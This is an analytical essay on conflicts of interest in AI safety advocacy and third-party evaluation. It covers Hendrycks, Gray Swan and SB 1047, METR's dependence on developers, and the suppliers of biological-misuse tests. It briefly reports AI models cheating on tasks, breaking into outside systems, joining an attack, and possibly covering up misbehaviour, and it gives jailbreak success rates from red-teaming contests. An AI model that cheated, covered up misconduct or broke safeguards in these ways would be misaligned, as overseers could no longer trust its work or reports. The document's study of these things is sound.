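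Status is even harder to trace. In an October 2024 letter in his newsletter, The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng described people who began with mild statements about the dangers of AI, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist. He said he had seen this happen but gave no names or numbers. His account is plausible, and it would apply equally to someone who becomes known for mocking the dangers.

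By September 2026, senior Trump administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described these attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. Critics on the other side, including Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, think the movement is too friendly to AI companies.

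### Power over the tests

An advocate can gain influence from a testing law without earning anything. Whoever writes a test decides which abilities count as dangerous and what score is too high. If a regulator adopts the test, developers have to change their models until they pass. In biology, a test that is too strict could lead developers to block questions that vaccine researchers need to ask, and one that is too lax could allow the release of a model that would help an attacker. A non-profit or an unpaid adviser can hold this power as easily as a shareholder, and selling a financial stake does not reduce it.

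*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), an unsigned article from the advocacy group Foundation for Freedom Online, makes this charge against the whole field. It describes a cycle in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear increases demand for evaluators. It objects that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees".

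The complaint has more merit than the article's evidence for it. Much of the article concerns where people used to work. Its first example is a researcher who once proposed limits on Donald Trump's Facebook posts and later advised an OpenAI grant programme on public participation in AI rules, which has little to do with testing models. The article also criticises METR because its chief executive supports open borders, though this has no obvious effect on the accuracy of METR's measurements.

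Johnson provides firmer evidence that evaluators are close to the people who write the rules. Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind California's law on standards for AI auditors, gave the closing remarks at the launch of a new group focused on AI evaluation. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum calling for standards for independent evaluators. The forum is an association of twelve organisations whose independence Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. So evaluators are helping to shape the rules for their own industry. Lawmakers would find it hard to write sensible rules without them, since few other people know how the tests work.

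How much power this gives any one evaluator depends on how many the government recognises and whether anyone can overrule them. Curi reported that the White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself. If that produced a single accepted evaluator, the evaluator would have considerable power over AI developers, but it would have little if it were one of a dozen that could use different methods and challenge each other's results.

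### A hypothetical gain

Money is easier to estimate, at least in form. All the figures here are invented, and they describe no actual company. The value of a mandate to an advocate with shares is roughly:

gain = developers covered × yearly fee per developer × company's market share × valuation multiple × advocate's holding

The valuation multiple is what investors think a company is worth divided by its annual revenue. Suppose a law covers ten developers, each of which pays $1 million a year for outside auditing and testing. That creates a market of $10 million a year. A company that wins 20% of it gains $2 million in annual revenue, and at a multiple of ten its value rises by $20 million. An advocate who owns 20% of the company is $4 million richer on paper.

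The formula multiplies five numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the gain. The unknown with the widest plausible range therefore matters most. The table changes one number at a time.

| Unknown | Starting value | Plausible range | Advocate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 10 | 5 to 20 | $2 million to $8 million |
| Yearly fee per developer | $1 million | $100,000 to $10 million | $400,000 to $40 million |
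| Market share | 20% | 2% to 50% | $400,000 to $10 million |
| Valuation multiple | 10 | 5 to 20 | $2 million to $8 million |
| Advocate's holding | 20% | 10% to 40% | $2 million to $8 million |

The gain ranges from $5,000 with every input at its lowest to $800 million with every input at its highest. Anyone who calls the stake trivial or enormous is therefore relying on assumptions about these inputs, and should state them.

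The fee has the widest range because the work involved in an "audit" varies so much. An accountant who checks that a developer kept its records might charge little. Specialists who spend months testing whether a model could help with a biological weapon would charge far more, and an embedded evaluator with permanent staff inside the developer might cost even more. Few prices are public. Gray Swan's UK government contract, worth about £129,000, is near the bottom of the range, but it was for a different kind of work. The clause that says how deep an audit must go may therefore be worth more to a testing company than the clause that makes audits compulsory, and Yandle would expect a bootlegger to care about such details.

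Market share is the next most uncertain number, and the only one that could easily be zero. In the statement announcing Hendrycks's divestment, Gray Swan said it would not become a compliance auditing company. If it had kept to that and also sold no testing tools to developers covered by the law, the size of the fee would not have affected the value of his stake.

The formula also overstates the gain, because it treats all the spending as a result of the law. Some developers would pay for testing anyway. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were already expanding their work with outside evaluators. If half of the $1 million fee would have been spent without a law, the advocate's gain falls from $4 million to $2 million. If the bill also has only an even chance of passing, the advocate's expected gain while lobbying for it is $1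 million, which is still a lot of money for most people.

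## The defence of advocates who hold such stakes

Even if Hendrycks's shares had value, his defenders can argue that the shares do not explain his views on AI, and that California would have made worse law by ignoring him because of them. Some of his allies made parts of this case during the fight over SB 1047. Anyone accused of a financial motive could make the other parts.

### Belief before the stake

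Someone who thinks AI could help cause an epidemic has a reason both to campaign for safety laws and to build tools that make models harder to misuse. Some owners of testing companies would therefore be advocates even if money never changed anyone's mind. A critic may notice that many of the people calling for tests also sell them, but the belief that AI is dangerous could fully explain that correlation.

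In Hendrycks's case, the dates mostly support this. In 2021, when he was a doctoral student, he predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk would re-enter "the fight to build safe advanced AI", according to TIME. He later founded the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Gray Swan launched in July 2024. Pirate Wires noted that the company had worked in private before then, but it would have had to do so for about three years to predate the forum post. The post is more a forecast about Musk than a warning, and Gray Swan launched less than 14 months after the extinction statement. Still, nothing suggests that Hendrycks became concerned about AI because he owned part of Gray Swan.

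The dates are weaker evidence of whether the stake affected his views later. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, writing about the actors' union that backed SB 1047, imagined a man whose house is in the path of a planned highway. The man learns that the road would also destroy a rare frog's habitat, and he becomes a passionate defender of the frog. He may be sincere, but he probably would not have cared if the road had gone elsewhere.

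Hendrycks studied AI safety for years before he took a financial stake in a business that depends on it, so the stake does not explain why he began to care about AI risk. But if new evidence suggested that the risk was smaller than he believed, the stake would give him a second reason to doubt that evidence.

Critics can also distinguish a belief that AI is dangerous from support for a particular remedy. Hendrycks was worried about AI well before Gray Swan launched, but the privacy committee added the audit mandate to SB 1047 only four weeks before the launch. He almost certainly already held his stake when he testified for the bill in July. A long-standing fear of AI does not explain why someone would favour compulsory audits over, say, stricter liability for developers, and a stake could influence that choice without the person noticing.

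Another reply is that donors were funding people who held this belief before any company did. VentureBeat reported in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety received over 90% of its funding via Open Philanthropy. The forum post predates the center, so grants to the center cannot have caused Hendrycks's concern, though they may have helped sustain it.

Hendrycks's conduct after he gave up his stake is probably better evidence of his motives than the dates are. If he had been campaigning because of the shares, his campaign should have faded once he gave them up, but he kept going. But by then he had publicly committed himself to the bill, and dropping it would have looked like an admission that the shares had motivated him.

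### Scarcity of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people specialise in testing advanced AI models. If that is right, a legislature that refused advice from anyone with a commercial tie would exclude many of them. The shortage is presumably worse for biological misuse, where a good adviser needs to understand both AI models and laboratory work.

Opponents of SB 1047 also complained about a lack of expertise. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill was written without "serious collaboration from AI's expert developers, investors or researchers". Lovely replied in *Lies and deception* that Hendrycks had contributed to the bill and had developed some of the leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Lovely is a journalist and, according to Astral Codex Ten, an effective altruist himself. Some opponents therefore faulted the bill for lacking experts,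 while others faulted it for relying on an expert who owned part of a company. A legislator would have found few experts who satisfied both groups.

The critics' best answer is that other experts were available. Fortune (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, among the bill's supporters. Lovely counted more than a hundred supporters among researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. They also had financial ties, but the bill would have imposed costs on their employers, so they mostly had a financial reason to oppose it. The non-profit evaluator METR also provided a technical witness.

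However, endorsing a bill takes far less time than helping to write one, and it isn't clear that Hinton or Bengio would have spent months on its technical definitions. The scarcity of people who would do that work is a good reason for legislators to listen to someone like Hendrycks, but they should still know about his shares.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who forcefully opposed SB 1047, later suggested a rule for people with such stakes. Fortune (2024) quoted him in December, after the veto, as saying that a venture capitalist like him "clearly" has a bias and should be "a voice" in the debate. He also said he was tired of venture capitalists taking the lead on regulation. The rule is sensible, but neither side had limited itself to being a voice. Casado's firm had run one of the most prominent campaigns against the bill, and Hendrycks's organisation had co-sponsored it.

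Excluding everyone with a financial interest would also have removed many of the bill's opponents. In a July 2024 note on a post, preserved in the Birdwatch Archive, X users complained that an article on safety advocates' conflicts had ignored the financial interests of critics such as Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Astral Codex Ten gave the example of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who wrote an article against the bill in Fortune. A congressional letter and a statement by Nancy Pelosi then cited her article. None of the three mentioned that Li had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

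Li's stake does not excuse Hendrycks's, but it shows that a rule aimed only at testing companies would be lopsided. Disclosure also matters more for both of them than for a venture capitalist, whose interest anyone can guess from the job title, because a reader who knew Li as a professor or Hendrycks as the director of a charity could not guess theirs.

### Arguments and testimony

Defenders can also reply that a law is good or bad whoever proposes it. This is true of arguments in the strict sense, where a listener can examine each step. One example is the argument that testing a model after its developer has released it for anyone to download comes too late, because the developer cannot get the copies back. The speaker's shares have no bearing on whether the steps are right, and rejecting the argument because of them would be an ad hominem fallacy.

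Testimony is different because the listener has to trust the speaker. Suppose the same person says that his company tested a model and found that it gave a novice real help in growing a dangerous virus, but that the details are too sensitive to publish. The listener has only his word for this, so anything that might distort his honesty or judgement is relevant. This is why lawyers ask expert witnesses who is paying them.

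The warning from the hypothetical expert with shares in a testing company raised a legislator's estimate of the danger from 10% to only about 17%. Suppose he instead hands over his test, and a laboratory with no stake runs it. The test comes out positive nine times in ten if the danger is real and one time in ten if it is not. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by nine, from 1 to 9 up to even, which raises the legislator's estimate from 10% to 50%. The expert's tendency to raise false alarms no longer affects the calculation, so she can reach this estimate without giving his word any weight.

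Most advocacy mixes claims that outsiders can check with claims that they can't. Anyone could read SB 1047 and check Hendrycks's description of its audits. Outsiders could not check what Gray Swan planned to sell, and nobody could yet check a forecast that future models would give serious help with biological weapons. Even when every argument can be checked, the speaker chooses which ones to present. A legislator who hears five sound arguments for testing, and nothing about a cheaper alternative, may be misled without hearing anything false. An advocate's financial interest is therefore a good guide to what they might have left out.

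This creates a problem for anyone who also argues that experts are scarce. If legislators need Hendrycks because few other people can judge these questions, they are trusting his word, and his financial interest is relevant. They need him less if they can judge his arguments for themselves. A defender can therefore use both replies only for different claims.

Defenders also have to apply the same standard to their opponents. Astral Codex Ten treated the attack on Hendrycks's motives as trolling, yet speculated about whether Pelosi's AI-heavy investments had influenced her opposition to the bill, while admitting that the idea was conspiratorial. Several readers complained that the post dismissed the other side as corrupt.

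Explanations that appeal to financial motives need evidence like any other claim. In the Astral Codex Ten comments, one reader suggested that Musk had backed SB 1047 because it would hurt his Californian rivals while xAI operated from Texas. Others pointed out that xAI was based in California and that the bill applied to any company doing business there.

### Surrendered equity and the $20 million figure

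Nine days after Gray Swan's launch, Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares in the company. His defenders treat this as better evidence of sincerity than a claim to be sincere, since someone who campaigned for SB 1047 only to enrich himself would have had little reason to give up shares he stood to profit from.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much Hendrycks gave up, and the best-known figure, the $20 million in the Astral Codex Ten post, is wrong. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, corrected it in a footnote after readers questioned it. He wrote that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount", but that Hendrycks "also says he turned down $20 million in equity" in xAI. The footnote gives no value for the Gray Swan stake.

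The $20 million therefore concerns a different company and a different decision, and it rests on Hendrycks's own account. The amount is plausible, since Semafor reported that Musk made nine-figure promises to top AI researchers while recruiting for xAI, but that report does not confirm what he offered an adviser.

The two decisions also seem to have come at different times. TIME reported in 2023 that Hendrycks held no xAI equity and took a salary of $1, so he had probably refused the shares before SB 1047 existed. In one way this helps him more than the original story did, because someone who has already passed up $20 million is unlikely to campaign for a state law to increase the value of a much smaller holding.

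But it also gives his critics a better argument. If Hendrycks saw in 2023 why a safety adviser should not own part of an AI company, he could have seen in early 2024 why a campaigner for a testing law should not own part of a testing company. He may have thought that a company selling defences did not pose the same problem. Many founders would probably think the same, which is a reason not to let them decide whether their own stakes are a problem.

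One commenter on Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks had been "caught with his hand in the cookie jar" and only then divested. "Caught" is unfair, because the company's website listed his title, but the commenter has a good point about the timing. Before the criticism, keeping the shares had no drawback for him. By 25 July, opponents could use them against the bill whenever he spoke. His decision shows that he valued something more than the shares, but that could have been the bill, his reputation or his influence. It does make it hard to believe the crudest version of the charge, that he supported the bill for the sake of his Gray Swan stake.

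A more recent case avoids the objection about timing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned over AI safety two months before his equity would have vested. He told Axios he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon left before his warning became famous, so he was not responding to critics of it. However, his resignation post drew more than 115 million views, so his case would not persuade a critic who thinks advocates want attention rather than money.

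## The opposite charge, that evaluators depend on the companies they test

Andreessen and Sacks suspect AI safety advocates of frightening the public for gain. Other critics worry that evaluators need developers' goodwill too much to give them bad news. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who worked on the state's new auditor laws, told Johnson that evaluators are careful about what they say to developers because "we want them to let us back in". She wondered what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Her account is second-hand and names no one, but it comes from a legislator who wants more outside auditing.

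The argument intensified in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access. Within days, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), answering the title's question with an unqualified no. A month later, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the law and security site Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

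### Bak-Coleman's chain of money and staff

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman made the broadest version of the charge on 28 November 2026. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter had called for developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and Bak-Coleman asked whether the forum's twelve members qualify. He argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators.

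One of his examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of Guidelight, which belongs to the forum. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce. Bak-Coleman's interactive chart shows these and many other links and cites a source for each. He disclosed that he used AI "extensively" to build it and asked readers to report mistakes, so the chart is best treated as a set of leads to check.

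Several of the links are documented. FAR.AI's announcement and Coefficient Giving's grant page confirm that Coefficient has supported both FAR.AI and Apollo Research. TIME reports that METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI.

But Bak-Coleman also writes that the charities "spool up" the evaluators, which fits METR's history poorly. Barnes told TIME that she left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations, and she started METR alone. Gyges adds that METR spun out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient had funded. So charity money helped METR grow, but the idea seems to have come from a dissatisfied employee of a developer. Barnes also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and a former job at a developer can leave someone resentful as easily as loyal.

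The link between investors and charities matters most because it would give evaluators' funders a stake in the companies being tested. Gyges says Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Bak-Coleman expected the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That reply has some force, since a donor who has given the shares away will not get richer if Anthropic does well. But if the charity keeps the shares, its budget and the amount it can give to evaluators still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

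METR's ties to Coefficient are now indirect. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone understood that the money would go to METR but concedes that this cannot be proved. Even without such an understanding, an evaluator may hesitate to anger people whose money reaches it through an intermediary, though less than it would if they funded it directly.

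Bak-Coleman judges independence with a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The policy has METR imagine publishing every potential conflict of the staff on a risk assessment, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman extends the test from those staff to the whole network of donors and charities, and asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Many would probably trust the results less. The comparison is imperfect, because a donor who fears an AI catastrophe has a reason to want accurate tests, and an oil company has no such reason. But Bak-Coleman is right that an evaluator cannot settle the matter by declaring itself independent.

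### Fees and free computing credits

A fee is the most obvious form of dependence. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. In a pooled scheme, several developers would pay into one fund, so no single developer would be the evaluator's client.

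How much a fee matters depends on its share of the evaluator's income. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small specialist company might not be. But the managers who run the Anthropic contract at Accenture may care a great deal about keeping it, whatever its importance to the firm.

METR avoids this problem by refusing fees, but it accepts free use of developers' models. For example, it investigated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model took part. The investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model through a developer's programming interface, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits free.

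METR told potential donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The credits for this one investigation equal 8% of that amount. METR can't spend credits on rent or salaries, so Gyges goes too far in arguing that they are as good as cash because they are the main thing AI companies sell, though he is confident that METR would never resell them. A developer can still stop supplying credits whenever it likes.

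The Hugging Face case also involved a non-financial dependence. METR ran the investigation with the help of a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family shared a tendency to hide misconduct, the model helping METR might miss the misconduct METR was looking for. The concern is plausible, since a week after METR's president testified to the US Senate about the incident, the organisation published a warning that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. METR could reduce this risk by using another developer's model, but not by paying for the same OpenAI model.

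### Access and the hope of being invited back

Developers probably have more power over evaluators through access than through fees, because control over access also affects evaluators who refuse money. Safety testing depends on developers voluntarily working with outsiders, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026). An evaluator that loses access may have few other options. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers who tested its models, and that developers' policies often discouraged such testing.

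Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them, while Anthropic could remove METR at any time. Gyges also called the comparison a "malicious lie". The evidence does not support that accusation, but the basic objection is sound and would apply to any evaluator without legal powers. Gyges also doubted that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands.

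In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving the promised access. It also set out what an evaluator's independence requires: no equity in the company under evaluation, and no financial or operational dependence on it. The operational requirement is hard for anyone to satisfy, because an outsider needs the developer's systems and staff to examine its private models and records.

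Short agreements also leave evaluators hoping for repeat work. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. But the agreement ran for eight weeks, and an extension needed both sides' consent, so METR might need Anthropic's permission to follow a lead it found near the end.

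Developers can also influence what evaluators publish and when. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a gap in a model's biological safeguards, because an early report could show an attacker how to exploit it. But the delay also gives the company some control over timing, and a critical report may matter less once the model is on sale and the press has moved on.

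Redaction can be more serious. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. In November it could no longer say this about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

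METR had kept the right to say whether redactions mattered and to share its broadest conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different view. In September, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment".

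### Jobs and friendships

Evaluators recruit from a small pool of people, many of whom work for developers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) said that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work at Anthropic or OpenAI one day has a reason to avoid making enemies there, and no contract or payment would reveal that incentive.

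Evidence for this mechanism is thinner than for the others. Bak-Coleman describes people who changed employers, but none of them is an evaluator who softened a finding and then joined the developer. Hedley moved the other way, from OpenAI towards an evaluator. Gyges points to Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Coefficient Giving, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That closely ties a developer to an important source of money for the field, but Karnofsky was a funder, so his career is little evidence of what evaluators do in the hope of a job.

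The social ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR said that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client, such as having lived with or dated someone at the company, would have to step aside. He suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. METR could do this fairly cheaply, and outsiders would learn more from the review than from a general statement about social ties.

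METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure lets readers discount a favourable report, but it doesn't reduce any bias that comes from an author's friendships.

### Findings that developers did not want

Evaluators can answer these critics by pointing to their published work. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of automating research and development, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Most of the tests that might have provided better evidence had become too easy for the model.

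METR disagreed with Anthropic more directly in November, when it reviewed the same part of the company's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. The published review included this criticism, although Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from it.

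This is good evidence that METR will contradict a developer in public while depending on it for access. Anthropic also gave METR more access in October, after METR had worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so such criticism does not seem to have made Anthropic stop inviting METR.

It is weaker evidence that METR would publish something seriously damaging. METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important question, whether the models were dangerous. A developer may welcome moderate criticism, because approval from a reviewer who never objects has little credibility. Readers also see only what evaluators publish, so they would have trouble telling if an evaluator had toned down a sentence or dropped a line of inquiry.

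An evaluator can avoid most of these pressures by working only from public information. *Review of the CB risk determination* did this for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had judged that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. The review objected that this judgement relied heavily on exercises with human experts. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers did not need an invitation to write this, but they could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had chosen to publish, and evaluators who want to see more often have to depend on the company for it.

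### Where the two charges conflict

Bak-Coleman makes parts of both charges. He dismisses warnings that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank claims", yet he thinks the evaluators funded by people with such fears are too close to AI companies. These views are consistent, because an evaluator can overstate the danger of AI in general and still judge leniently the model of a developer that gave it access.

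The two charges contradict each other when they concern the same finding, because an estimate of a model's risk cannot be both too high and too low. Critics could still use METR's November review to support either charge. Those who suspect alarmism can point to the threshold, and those who suspect leniency can point to the low risk of catastrophe. But critics who would read any result as proof of bias cannot use that result to judge the evaluator.

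A better test would compare how evaluators treat developers that cooperate with how they treat developers that refuse. If evaluators are lenient in exchange for access, cooperative developers should receive more favorable reports than their models deserve, and rival evaluators working from public evidence could sometimes detect this. If evaluators profit from alarm, their general forecasts should be more alarming than their own measurements support.

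Some critics think evaluation is too lenient for reasons unrelated to money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators let companies carry on until a third party can show a particular system to be dangerous, when the companies should have to prove their systems safe. This objection would apply equally to an evaluator with no ties to any developer.

Remedies for this dependence could still leave evaluators with a financial interest in more testing. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would meet Gyges's main objection, because developers could no longer turn them away. If the law also required developers to pay for the work, it would guarantee evaluators the kind of market that critics of SB 1047 feared the bill would create for Gray Swan. Public funding would make evaluators financially independent of the developers they test, but they would still gain from persuading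 the government that more testing is necessary.

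## Who supplies tests for biological misuse, and their part in policy

SB 1047 never took effect, and Gray Swan found customers without it. Charities, consultancies and a gene-therapy company also supply biological tests, and they would gain from a testing law in different ways.

### Gray Swan since 2024

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. The company's announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), reports more than 20 customers among AI developers and other large companies, and 11 recent system cards (the reports developers publish with new models) that cite Gray Swan's work. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind as users and reports that annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters.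 Madrona, an investor, gave no starting figure, so the business may still be small.

This history supports the company's 2024 claim that its business model did not depend on the bill. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* offers the explanation that system cards have become standard practice and have to show how a developer tested its model against misuse. Custom therefore created some of the demand that a mandate would have created. A law might still increase sales, because it can bring forward what Wing calls "the moment when an industry standard changes a tool" from something nice to have into a required expense.

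Pirate Wires also looks better in hindsight on one point, because the companies that SB 1047 was aimed at did become Gray Swan customers, although in 2024 it named no developer that planned to buy. It was wrong to think they would need the bill to make them buy. By the time they became customers, Hendrycks had announced that he was giving up his stake, which would probably have risen in value.

Gray Swan promised in 2024 not to become a compliance auditor, and its *Latest News* page still lists that statement. Link describes three products: Shade, the automated attack tool; Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while an AI system is running; and Arena, a site where people compete to break models. None of these is an audit, which fits the promise but doesn't show whether Gray Swan has kept it in every contract. A developer could still put Shade's results in a compliance file, as Pirate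 Wires predicted. Link mentions regulation once in the announcement, warning that tighter rules around the world are raising the cost of using unsecured AI. This warning uses regulation as a selling point, but the announcement names no law and offers no help in complying with one.

Developers also sponsor the prizes in Gray Swan's contests. Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped raise the prize pool to $170,000 for a 2025 contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, analyses the results. Hendrycks co-wrote it with Gray Swan's co-founders Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, so they were still doing research together,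 but this doesn't show that he still held shares.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported a larger contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The prizes go to contestants, but Gray Swan records the attacks and uses them to train Shade and Cygnal. It also runs private contests for developers, whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

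In April 2025, Gray Swan announced that the US government's AI safety institute had joined its British counterpart as a judge of that year's contest. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later worked with Gray Swan on a contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 models and broke each one at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency helped design the analysis and would receive data from the contest. The paper mentions no payment. Gray Swan has become close to regulators, as Pirate Wires had warned, but these projects are research rather than lobbying.

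### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

By December 2026, Gray Swan was also publishing its own scores for developers' models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how well a model's safeguards resist attempts to get help with biological weapons. The score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Among the newest of the 54 models on that benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 2.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 6.2%.

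Those rates are for single attempts, but an attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once within 24 tries, and past Neon's within 11. Real attempts are not independent, because many exploit the same weakness and a developer may ban an account that keeps trying. Getting past the safeguards also doesn't mean the answer would help anyone build a weapon.

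Gray Swan scores companies that pay it, so the charge that evaluators depend on developers now applies to it at least as much as the older charge that it would profit from alarm. Kolter, its chief scientist, also sits on OpenAI's board. According to Wing Venture Capital, he chairs the Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model it considers unsafe. He therefore helps oversee a developer that Gray Swan both sells to and publicly scores. Wing presents the role as an advantage, but it is also a conflict of interest under the National Academies committee's definition. It is arguably a more direct conflict than Hendrycks had in 2024, because OpenAI is already a customer and the conflict doesn't depend on a bill passing.

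None of this shows that the scores are wrong. The tracker has a published independence policy, a way to report errors and a log of changes. Gray Swan also says it publishes every result, and if so, a customer cannot have a bad score left out. Some scores are certainly unwelcome to customers. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs on a test of ordinary tasks, while Astra cheated in 0.8%. Gray Swan has a good reason to keep its test questions private, since developers could otherwise train on them, but this means outsiders cannot rerun the tests and have to trust the company.

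Results for Gray Swan's own product are the hardest to take on trust. On 2 December the tracker's log recorded a result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)" on a test of hidden malicious instructions. The label suggests that Gray Swan had added its Cygnet technology to another company's model. In Gray Swan's November contest, a model listed simply as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 to break. If the Cygnet version did much better, the finding would be useful but would also advertise Gray Swan's product, so a laboratory with no stake in the company should repeat the test.

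### The suppliers in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, shows which outsiders a large developer uses. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but it built many of the biological ones with other organisations or got them from elsewhere.

| Test | Outside supplier | Anthropic's mark for a notable result | Result with Mythos 5.1 |
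|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | 0.221, the average for human experts | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | SecureBio | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 |
| Designing RNA sequences | Dyno Therapeutics | Better than 75% of human participants | Passed |
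| Predicting which altered virus shells will form | Dyno Therapeutics | Better than an existing protein model | Passed |
| Defending a crop against an engineered disease | Frontier Design Group | None given | Graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists' |

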